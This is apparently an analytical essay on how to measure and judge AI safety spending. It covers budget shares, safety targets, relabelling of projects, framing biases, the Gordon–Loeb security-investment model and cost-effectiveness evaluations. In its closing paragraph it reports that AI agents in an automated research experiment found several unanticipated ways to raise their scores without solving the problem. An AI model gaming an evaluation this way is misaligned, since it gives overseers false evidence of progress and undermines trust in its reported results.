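A share of a company's own budget is reasonable evidence about its priorities, because the company could have spent the money on something else. The gap between 12% and 6% suggests that Anthropic used its AI researchers for safety more readily than it used its research compute in general. But the gap may only mean that safety projects are easier to hand over to AI.

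Shares can also reveal trends if the analyst tracks both the numerator and the denominator. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a strong downward trend in safety's share of the research Anthropic publishes. It also offers an innocent explanation, which is that capabilities teams may have started publishing more. If a company publishes 50 safety papers out of 100 one year and 60 out of 200 the next, safety's share drops from 50% to 30% while the number of safety papers rises by a fifth. Reporting the absolute amounts beside the percentage keeps readers from mistaking a falling share for a fall in safety output.

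The share of a budget spent on safety does not measure results, and output need not rise in proportion to spending even when the work goes well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capabilities requires several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. For example, if each step takes ten times the compute of the last, a laboratory that cuts its capability compute by 70% falls only about half a step behind. Safety research may have similar diminishing returns, in which case doubling its share would less than double what it achieves.

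### Three targets

Several groups have gone beyond reporting shares and proposed what they should be. Their targets use different denominators, and they have different purposes.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which it hoped to do within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over those four years. The words "to date" fixed the denominator in 2023, though many people remember the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's compute. If the company had secured 100 units by then, the pledge was worth 20 units in total. Those 20 units would be only 2% of its compute if the total later grew to 1,000 units.

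OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. His sources also said that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Under the second interpretation, nobody could have shown before 2027 that the company had broken its promise.

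In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that AI was advancing quickly towards systems that could act on their own, while researchers had not solved basic problems such as how to make those systems honest or test them for dangerous abilities. They also cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of publications on AI concerned safety.

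The one-third target applies to a budget that covers salaries as well as compute, and it includes "ethical use", which covers work on matters such as fairness that Anthropic may not have counted in its 6%. We therefore can't tell from the 6% exactly how far the company is from the target. In the imaginary laboratory with an $11 billion research budget, one third would be about $3.7 billion, but the entire staff costs $1 billion. Even if every researcher worked on safety, the laboratory would need to give safety at least a quarter of its research compute to reach the target. If 20% of the researchers still worked on safety, it would need to give safety about 35% of the compute. The call gives good reasons for spending much more than 1 to 3%, but they would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third.

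The most recent of the three, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), proposes that companies slow the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses, and that they publish their allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks. It includes an example of a company's compute with and without a limit on capability research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
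|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

The 66% appears to consist of 64% for capability research and 2% for customer use that the company later trains on. "Everything else" without pacing is 4% for classifiers that detect misuse, 4% for research with minimal effects on capabilities and 7% for idle chips. The 4% for research with minimal effects on capabilities is about 6% of all research compute in the example, which happens to match the share that Anthropic reported for safety. An advocate could accurately say that such a company spends 4% of all its compute or 6% of its research compute on this research, or 8% of all its compute if the classifiers count too.

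A limit on capability research doesn't guarantee any particular amount for safety. In the example, the company frees 46 percentage points of its compute and uses 32 of them to serve customers. That leaves 14 points for everything else, and not all of that has to be safety research. The proposal is easier for a company to accept because the company can earn money from most of the compute it redirects. A supporter who wants more safety research would need a separate minimum for it. Dean and Larsen's 20% is a ceiling on capability research, while OpenAI's 20% was an amount promised for safety, so the match is a coincidence.

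In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a narrower definition of capability work to the simplest rule, which would count all of a company's work and so cut everything equally. They give two reasons: companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and continued public access to models would spread both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

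### How targets reward relabelling

A company can meet a target by changing its work or by relabeling it. Suppose a laboratory uses 6% of its research compute for safety and promises 20%. It could move 14 percentage points of compute from capability research, which might delay its next model. It could also, with almost no sacrifice, find existing projects that use 14% of its compute and help with safety in some way, and call them safety research.

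A manager could truthfully classify plenty of commercially useful work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and it also makes the model a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A ceiling on capability research also tempts a company to relabel its work, since the company gains whenever it can move a project out of the capped category.

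Relabelling is less of a danger when a company publishes a share without having promised a particular figure, though the company may still want to look good. This is one reason to give Anthropic's 6% some weight, and the company also chose a rule that lowered its own number. But the rule requires someone to judge whether a project serves safety and capability equally, and that person would be under pressure if a law or a public promise depended on the result.

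Dean and Larsen use a stricter definition, counting compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. A project that is 90% about safety would probably count as safety under Anthropic's rule, but as capability work under theirs if the remaining 10% made models more capable. A laboratory could therefore report a noticeably lower safety share for the same research under Dean and Larsen's definition.

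Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, because they want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their activities to escape it. They also advise against spending much effort on classifying projects that use little compute, because those hardly affect the total. That advice suits a limit on capabilities better than a safety target, since some of the most useful safety research may be among the small projects.

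Outside checks can make relabelling harder. Dean and Larsen propose that an independent auditor verify each disclosure, and that the company describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A large training project disguised as safety research would have a high chance of being chosen, and other researchers could then object to the label. They also want companies to publish the figures somewhere that misreporting is penalized, such as in their financial disclosures.

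The strict definition also has a drawback. A company under a 20% ceiling must pay for any safety research with capability benefits out of that 20%, where it competes with training better models. The company might then drop some of its most useful safety work, such as research on making models more reliable, in favour of projects chosen mainly because they are clearly not capability research.

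## When a small share misleads and when shares matter

### Errors of proportion

A small fraction of a huge budget can still be a large sum. In 1983, Ronald Reagan said that a $4.6 billion jobs programme "would add virtually nothing to the federal budget". *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) quotes the remark as a striking example of insensitivity to money. The federal government spent about $800 billion in 1983, so the programme would have taken a little over half a percent of the budget. The same money would have paid 230,000 people $20,000 each. Whether that was a good use of $4.6 billion depended on what those people would have produced, not on the size of the federal budget.

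A small unit cost becomes a large total when the volume is large. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent per query, a developer that handles a billion queries a day would pay $1 million a day for it, or $365 million a year. If the check also delays each answer by half a second, users together wait about 139,000 hours a day, which at $10 an hour comes to another $507 million a year. A person reading one answer can't do anything useful with half a second, but an AI agent that makes 2,000 calls in a row would finish its task about 17 minutes later.

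The check can still be worth its large total cost. If it protects against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the $365 million breaks even when the check lowers the disaster's yearly probability by about 0.04 percentage points. We can't tell from the cost of a tenth of a cent per query whether the check lowers the probability by that much.

A fixed sum also looks cheaper each year if the budget around it is growing. The $1 billion safety proposal fell from 22% of Anthropic's revenue to 1.5%, but the money would buy no more researchers or chips than before, and fewer researchers if the AI boom pushes up salaries. An advocate who thinks the proposal has become a better deal needs a reason to believe that its benefit has grown. Companies with more revenue may be building more dangerous models, in which case the same safety work would prevent a larger expected loss. But that argument depends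 on the size of the danger, which the advocate should estimate directly.

People can also reject a cheap measure because it takes a large share of a small budget. Doubling the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, would cost about $10 million. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together make that much in capital investments about every seven minutes. Whether Congress should spend the money depends on what the extra $10 million would achieve.

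### Many small overheads

Suppose a developer adopts thirty safety measures, each with an overhead of 1%. If each measure adds 1% to the cost of running the original model, as when classifiers each read the same answer, the total cost rises by 30%. If each measure adds 1% to the combined cost of the model and all earlier measures, as when a monitor also reads the other monitors' reports, the costs compound and the total rises by 1.01^30 − 1, or about 35%.

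At 1% each, compounding contributes just under five of the 35 percentage points, and the rest comes from the number of measures. Compounding matters much more when the overheads are larger. Thirty measures at 5% each raise costs by 150% if they add up and by 332% if they compound.

Because safety measures overlap, the developer may have chosen a bad package even if the case for each measure was plausible. Suppose each measure catches half of the attacks that get past the ones before it. Out of 100 attacks, the first measure catches 50, the second catches 25 and the tenth catches about 0.1. All ten have the same 1% overhead, but the tenth does 1/512 as much good as the first. It might still be worth having if a single successful attack would be catastrophic. A developer who asks only whether the company can spare another 1% won't learn whether the tenth measure is worth adding, and would judge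 an eleventh or twelfth the same way.

People easily overlook how separate choices combine. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions to consider together. In the first, 84% preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Together, those two answers, which 73% of the students gave, amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite answers give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When the researchers showed the combined versions to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one.

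A developer can get the same benefit from a single list of all thirty measures that shows what each one adds to the others and gives the total cost at the bottom.

### Experiments on relative thinking

Tversky and Kahneman also ran the best-known experiment on how people judge a saving by its share of a price. They asked participants to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for a total of $140. The salesman mentions that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, has the calculator for $5 less. For one group of 93 people, the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, and 68% said they would make the trip. For another 88 people, the calculator cost $125 and the jacket $15, and only 29% would go. The drive, the saving and the total bill were the same for both groups, but the $5 was a third of the calculator's price for the first group and 4% for the second.

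The effect is real, though probably smaller than those figures suggest. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,228 people, using a vase and a wall hanging and adjusting the prices for 2014. It found that 49% would travel for a discount on the cheap item and 32% for the same discount on the expensive one, a gap of 17 percentage points compared with 39 in the original.

The wider theory that people sort money into mental accounts, and treat a dollar differently depending on the account, has held up fairly well. Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 classic problems and found support for 11 results, mixed support for three and none for three. Priolo and colleagues, in *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, confirmed every effect they tested in their pooled data, although some effects may be weaker in poorer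 countries.

Prices in real shops fit the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser compared what different stores charged for the same product. When one product cost twice as much as another on average, its price varied about 1.86 times as much between stores. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on everything, the variation would have been about the same for cheap and expensive products. Shoppers apparently try hardly any harder to save $15 on a $150 product than to save $5 on a $50 one.

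Saving $5 may or may not be worth a 20-minute drive, but the answer should not depend on which item is on sale, as it does for many people. A manager with the same habit might question a $5 million safety measure in a $20 million project but approve it without discussion in a $2 billion one.

Relative thinking affects how people judge benefits as well as costs. In their first study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small country, choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by providing clean water to Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a jobs programme and a transport programme, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme received an average of 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20.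 When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger and 42% had no preference.

The second study found a bigger difference. The researchers told 162 students about an aircraft carrying water-purification equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The equipment would meet another 45% of the need in a small camp and another 2% in a large one. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the aircraft to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. The researchers had excluded the 17% of students who thought the aircraft would save more people in the small camps, so confusion about the number of lives does not explain the result.

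Slovic and other colleagues found in 2002 that a percentage can even make a smaller benefit look larger. They asked people how strongly they would support buying safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 among people told the equipment would save 150 lives, and 13.6 among people told it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is 147. This is probably because few people have a sense of whether 150 is a lot here, while everyone can see that 98% is close to 100%.

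These preferences weaken when people see the options together or have time to think. In their third study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues described three diseases on separate pages and asked how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% of respondents set a higher number for more common diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The researchers then showed respondents three treatments side by side that would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. Most respondents now ranked them by the number saved, and only about 16% by the proportion.

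In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) asked people to choose between saving 225 of 300 lives and saving 230 of 920. Both the number and the proportion of lives saved influenced their choices, but on reflection most participants agreed that it was a mistake to save fewer lives for the sake of a higher proportion. In *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, Mata (2016) likewise attributes the preference to faulty reasoning rather than to a general liking for high proportions.

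Relative thinking can also distort how people judge AI safety measures. Lowering the risk of a disaster from 10% to 9.9% sounds hardly worth the trouble, while lowering the risk of a different disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% sounds better because it halves the risk. Both measures lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so they have the same expected benefit if the disasters would be equally bad. Relative thinking can therefore lead people to spend too much when they compare a cost with a huge budget, and too little when they compare a benefit with a huge danger.

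An advocate can also raise the percentage by measuring against a narrower danger. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when told it worked in half of cases. A developer could similarly describe the same filter, accurately, as blocking half of all attacks or as blocking every attack of one common type, and buyers might prefer the second description.

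### When a fixed share is right

Under one set of conditions, an organisation should give safety the same share of its budget however large the budget becomes. Suppose it divides a budget X among several activities to maximise their total benefit, and spending x_i on activity i produces a benefit of a_i ln x_i, where ln is the natural logarithm and the constant a_i is a weight for how much the activity matters. Every doubling of spending on an activity then adds the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

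1. The marginal benefit of activity i is a_i / x_i. At the best division this equals the same number, λ, for every activity, because otherwise the organisation could gain by moving a dollar from one activity to another.
2. It follows that x_i = a_i / λ, and adding up all the activities gives X = (sum of a) / λ.
3. Replacing λ gives x_i = a_i X / (sum of a).

Each activity's share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, so the share does not depend on the total budget, X. If safety research has a weight of 1 and everything else has a combined weight of 4, safety should get 20% of the budget whether the total is $100 million or $10 billion.

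The organisation would choose the same shares if the activities depended on one another so that the total benefit was the spending on safety multiplied by the fourth power of the spending on everything else. Neither would then be worth anything without the other. The logarithm of that product is the logarithm of safety spending plus four times the logarithm of the other spending, which is the sum the organisation was already maximising.

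Other assumptions give very different results. In the table, the rest of the budget always has logarithmic returns with a weight of 4, and only the assumption about safety changes.

| Returns to safety spending | Best share of $200 million | Best share of $1 billion | Best share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, but others already spend $100 million on this work | 0% | 12% | 19% |
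| Proportional to the square root of spending | 20% | 46% | 78% |
| One necessary task that costs $40 million | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

With square-root returns, the benefit of extra safety spending falls more slowly than the benefit of extra spending on everything else, so safety should take a larger share as the budget grows. The weight in that row is set to make the best share 20% at a budget of $200 million. If safety requires only a single task, such as keeping an emergency team on call, the organisation should pay for that task and spend nothing more on safety. If it instead kept to a fixed share of 20%, it would spend $2 billion on a $40 million job once its budget reached $10 billion.

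The row with outside funding matters to proposals that every company spend the same share on safety. If a laboratory's safety research adds to work that universities and charities already fund, the formula gives the best share of everyone's combined spending. A small laboratory might sensibly leave that research to others and spend its own money elsewhere. This reasoning does not apply to securing its own models, because nobody else will do that for it.

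Even with logarithmic returns, the best share for safety changes when the weights change. If more capable models doubled safety's weight from 1 to 2, its best share would rise from 20% to a third. The weights also depend on whose benefit counts, since a company that ignores harm to outsiders will give safety a lower weight than a government would. Targets such as OpenAI's 20% and the one third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for are therefore best read as judgments about a particular moment, and their supporters should expect to revise them.

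The model has a flaw at very low spending. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model implies that spending nothing on any listed activity would be infinitely bad, and therefore that the organisation must fund everything on the list. The model should not be used to show that a neglected activity deserves at least some money, because that conclusion is built into the logarithm.

### Proportional and absolute growth

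In a forum exchange on AI strategy, one commenter favoured comparing changes in research spending by proportion rather than absolute size, because research has diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easier problems. An increase from $1 million to $10 million therefore achieves far more than one from $10,001 million to $10,010 million, although both add $9 million. The first increase does about 2,560 times as much good as the second if returns are logarithmic, and about 48 times as much if they follow a square root.

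Another commenter replied with a guess at the argument for absolute size. The effort needed to raise safety research from $1 million to $10 million might instead persuade researchers to be more cautious, cutting general AI research by 1%, from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. The slowdown would plausibly be worth more because there is so much more general research, provided that slowing it is good at all. The commenter was not sure that absolute size was the right measure.

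The point about diminishing returns is right for two increases within the same field, or in two fields that matter equally. It does not settle the choice in the reply, which is between expanding safety research and cutting general AI research. The proposed $100 million cut is about eleven times the $9 million increase, but it would shrink general research by only 1%, while the increase would make safety research ten times larger. If both fields had logarithmic returns, the cut would do as much good as the increase only if general research were harmful and had about 229 times the weight of safety research. Someone who thinks general AI research is the main source of danger might accept a number like that, but someone who thinks it mostly produces better medicines and software would not accept that the cut does any good.

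Another commenter pointed out that returns do not always diminish. Some kinds of research have thresholds, below which extra money achieves little. If a useful experiment needs a $5 million cluster of chips, a group whose budget grows from $1 million to $2 million may learn nothing new, while the increase from $4 million to $5 million may matter most. An analyst who assumes diminishing returns would wrongly value the first increase above the second.

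Describing growth in doublings also hides how quickly the cost of each doubling rises. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling brings the same benefit, but going from $1 million to $2 million costs $1 million, while going from $512 million to $1,024 million costs $512 million. A campaign to double safety spending can therefore go from a bargain to poor value as spending grows.

### What the payer can afford

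A measure's cost as a share of the payer's budget matters when it could strain the payer's finances. An audit that costs $3.1 million a year takes 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 31% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The smaller company might have to dismiss staff or close. If its closure would be a loss to society, that loss is part of the audit's total cost, so the same audit costs society more when a small company has to pay for it. This is a good reason to exempt small companies or subsidise their audits, but it doesn't show that auditing them does no good.

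Whether a company can afford a safety measure depends more on its profit margin than on its revenue. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million in revenue and adopt a measure that raises all their costs by 5%. The first has costs of $60 million, so its profit falls from $40 million to $37 million. The second has costs of $96 million, so its profit of $4 million becomes a loss of $0.8 million. If competitors do not adopt the measure, the second company cannot easily raise its prices to cover the added cost, and this seemingly small increase could drive it out of the market. If every competitor has to adopt it, prices can rise and the risk is much lower.

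### Using a share as evidence

The next dollar should go wherever its marginal benefit is highest. A field's share of the budget matters only as evidence of that benefit, and it can be weak evidence. Suppose two research fields each receive $1 million, or 0.1% of a $1 billion budget, and the benefit from each is a weight multiplied by the logarithm of its spending. If the first field's weight is $10 million, the next dollar spent there produces $10 of benefit. If the second field's weight is $100,000, the next dollar produces 10 cents. An extra dollar is therefore worth spending only in the first field, even though both have the same share.

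A small share is better evidence of a missed opportunity when there is a separate reason to think the problem is important and when few informed funders have looked at it. If many have looked and declined, the field may be small because its projects are poor. The most direct check is to ask researchers what their best unfunded project is, what it would cost and what it would achieve. A field with a tiny share and no good unfunded projects needs people or ideas before it can use more money.

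## Estimating how much risk the money removes

The weakest number in most arguments for funding AI safety is the estimate of how much a measure lowers the probability of a disaster. An analyst can take the measure's cost from a company's accounts, but the reduction in risk is the difference between the chance of a disaster with the measure and the chance without it, and nobody can observe both.

Waiting for evidence helps very little when the disaster is rare. Suppose a measure might cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the measure works and 82% if it does nothing. Someone who began with even odds that it works should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a disaster.

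If an estimate of this number is ten times too high, the expected benefit will also be ten times too high. Analysts have four main ways to estimate the number.

| Method | What the analyst does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect on a proxy | Tests the measure on something observable, such as attacks blocked | The risk falls in step with the proxy |
| Expert judgment | Asks informed people for the probability with and without the measure | Experts can judge very small differences |
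| Assumed curve | Picks a formula that links spending to the remaining risk | The formula has the right shape and steepness |
| Programme evaluation | Counts what a programme produced and divides by its cost | The output lowers risk and would not have appeared anyway |

### Proxies and expert judgment

A filter that blocks 95% of attacks in testing may remove much less than 95% of the risk. Suppose the chance that someone causes a disaster with an AI system's help is 1%, and 30% of that risk comes through this company's models. If the filter stops 60% of determined attackers, and half of the attackers it stops get the same help elsewhere, the risk falls by 1% × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.09 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the 0.95 points you would get by applying the test result to the whole 1%. The tests support only the 95% figure, so the analyst has to guess the others.

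Asking experts for the whole figure avoids the chain of guesses, but the experts may disagree enormously. If five of them estimated the fall in risk at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage point, the mean would be 0.22 and the median 0.01. A measure that costs $1 billion and guards against a $1 trillion disaster has to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points to break even, so its expected benefit would exceed its cost on the mean estimate but not on the median. The mean is the right figure for an expected benefit if each expert is equally likely to be correct. But 90% of it comes from the most optimistic expert, so the analyst should find out why that person disagrees with the others before relying on it.

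### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists often assume a curve relating spending to risk instead. Charles Jones, for example, included a parameter for effectiveness in his model of safety spending. The best-known curves of this kind come from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect information such as a customer list.

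In their model, an attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v, and costs the company λ if it succeeds. The expected loss is therefore v × t × λ. Spending an amount z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z.

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

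Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar helps, but less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings perfect safety. They also assume that extra protection has no set-up cost and that the company cares only about average outcomes. They study two families of curves: v/(αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1, and v^(αz + 1). In both, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

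Suppose a company has an expected loss of $100 million, and spending z reduces it to $100 million / (1 + z/$10 million).

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| $21.6 million | $31.6 million | $53.2 million |
| $36.8 million | $21.4 million | $58.2 million |
| $100 million | $9.1 million | $109.1 million |

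The sum is lowest when (1 + z/$10 million)² = 10, which gives z = $21.6 million. A company that spent the full 37% would waste money, because its last dollar would prevent only 46 cents of loss. When β is 1, as it is for this curve, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends little on how well the spending works, over a certain range. If it takes $5 million to halve the loss instead of $10 million, the company should spend $17.4 million. If it takes $50 million, the company should spend $20.7 million, but the net gain falls from about $60 million to $9 million. If it takes $100 million or more, the company should spend nothing. An advocate therefore can't use the 37% to argue that a company should spend up to that amount, because under the model, some measures may not be worth buying at all.

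The bound holds if each dollar removes no larger a *proportion* of the remaining loss than the dollar before. In the example, the first $10 million removes half of the loss and the next $10 million removes a third of what is left. Let E be the original expected loss and s the fraction of it that remains at the best level of spending.

1. The last dollar prevents $1 of loss, which is a proportion 1/(sE) of what remains.
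2. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so s is at most e^(−z/(sE)).
3. Rearranging gives z ≤ E × s × ln(1/s).
4. The quantity s × ln(1/s) is never greater than 1/e, so z is never greater than E/e.

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the result to many curves.

### Applying the bound to AI

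In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the bound to companies that use AI agents. They advise a company to add up the expected harm from its agents' actions and spend no more than a third of the total on human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping. A company whose agents take 10 million actions a year, with an expected harm of $1 each, would spend at most about $3.3 million.

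That gives a manager a quick check on a budget, but its accuracy depends on the $1 figure. The book also has a formula for how many of an agent's actions a person should review. It depends on the harm from each unreviewed action, which Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge nobody has measured in a real deployment. Gordon and Loeb's λ also covers only the company's own loss, while an agent that breaks into another firm's systems does most of its damage to someone else. A company that counted only its own losses would set the limit too low for society.

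The bound also fails for some plausible curves. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of the original assumptions and make the best spending almost 50% of the expected loss. In a simple case at the edge of his construction, spending z leaves an expected loss of $100 million × (1 − z/$100 million)², and the best spending is $50 million. Each additional $10 million removes a larger proportion of the remaining loss, from 19% for the first to 31% for the fifth.

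Willemson relaxed a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness and found that the best amount to spend could approach the entire expected loss. For example, a building might have 100 equally weak locks, each responsible for $1 million of expected loss. If replacing a lock costs $950,000, every replacement is worth making, and the owner should spend $95 million to prevent $100 million of expected losses. Some AI security work may be like this, since a thief who wants a model's weights (the numbers that define it) needs only one unprotected copy.

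Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who decides how much to invest, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the potential loss from a breach. The original model holds the chance of an attack fixed, which suits accidents better than deliberate attempts to get round a safeguard.

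Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets. It works best for a company that suffers many moderate losses, can estimate from experience how much risk its spending removes, and can insure against a bad year. Other researchers have refined the model for such companies; for example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts.

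Extinction differs in all these respects. It would happen once, no insurer could pay out afterwards, and there is no record to estimate a curve from. People may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a very bad outcome, in which case the best amount to spend would be higher than the model gives. Even if the bound held, it would seldom rule out any proposed spending. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 trillion is an expected loss of $100 trillion, and 37% of that is $37 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States.

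### Evaluating individual programmes

A programme evaluation starts from what the money has already bought. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025) compares YouTube channels about AI safety by their cost per minute of viewing. It multiplies views by the length of each video and the share that people watch, and then by three weights:

- The audience weight measures how influential the viewers are, and is usually between 0.1 and 100.
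- The fidelity weight measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber.
- The alignment weight runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the funder wants to spread.

The cost includes the creators' time, even if unpaid, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. By this method, the good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Buying YouTube advertisements to promote existing videos would produce about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality.

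The weights affect the result at least as much as the viewing figures do. Miles's channel had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 per dollar, and the audience weight multiplies that by 12. That weight was a personal judgment, based partly on conversations in which everyone named Miles first.

Even the measured inputs were disputed. One creator calculated that his short videos deserved a score of 389 instead of the published 18. He said the study had understated his viewing time about tenfold and put his costs at $24,000 when he had spent $8,000. Abramovitch replied that the cost was nearer $26,000, because the creator's earlier unpaid weeks should count. With that cost and the creator's viewing figures, the score would be about 120, still almost seven times the published one.

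These figures are averages over past spending, as the study acknowledges. A channel that already reaches most of the people who might be interested could have an excellent average even if another $100,000 would achieve little.

Models of researcher training use a similar method, but count years of research. They adjust each year for the quality of the work and subtract what the trainees would have done anyway. In one such model, funding one research scientist produced 87 adjusted years, and funding one PhD student produced 8. Since 87 years is longer than any research career, most of that figure must come from the quality adjustment or from assumed knock-on effects.

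Subtracting what would have happened without the money matters just as much. Suppose a $2 million programme trains 50 people, and 20 of them become safety researchers for five years each. The programme appears to have produced 100 years of research at $20,000 a year. But if 12 of the 20 would have entered the field anyway, it added only 40 years, at $50,000 each. The salaries of the eight extra researchers are a further cost, and probably a much larger one.

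Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has calculated cost-effectiveness in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so the unit allows comparisons with health programmes. But the calculation still depends on an estimate of how much the money lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a $10 million project lowers the chance that 8 billion people die by one in a million. It prevents 8,000 expected deaths, which at 30 DALYs each is 24 DALYs averted per $1,000. If the true reduction is one in a hundred million, the project averts 0.24 DALYs per $1,000.

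### Whether outputs track risk

Critics object that these evaluations measure viewing time and numbers of researchers, while funders want to reduce risk. A person can watch forty minutes of video about AI risk and do nothing afterwards, and a newly trained safety researcher might work on an unimportant problem or move to capability research. A precise cost per unit of output is of little use if the output does little to reduce risk.

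The defence of counting outputs is that funders have to choose between programmes anyway, and the counts help them avoid obvious waste. If two channels make similar videos for similar viewers and one costs ten times as much per minute, the more expensive one needs special justification. This works because viewing probably affects risk in about the same way for both channels, so funders can compare them without estimating that effect. Counting outputs doesn't help funders choose between a channel and a security team, or decide whether either reaches its break-even risk reduction.

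Evaluators can also count the people who went into AI safety because of a project, which is closer to the goal of reducing risk. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. If that is true and there were no others, the channel cost about $330,000 per career, and if there were thirty in total, it cost about $33,000. A survey of people in the field would narrow that range at little cost. GiveWell's estimates for bednets are more reliable because randomised trials have linked the nets to fewer deaths, and nobody can run such a trial for extinction.

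### Automated research

Estimates of what research costs may soon be out of date, because AI agents have begun to do some of it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers.

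Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The total costs probably differed less than the hourly rates. At an assumed $200 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $22,400, compared with $18,000 for the agents. But the agents achieved far more for similar money, and a laboratory can start another nine whenever it likes. The $18,000 leaves out the time people spent building the test and checking the results. The checking was necessary because the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

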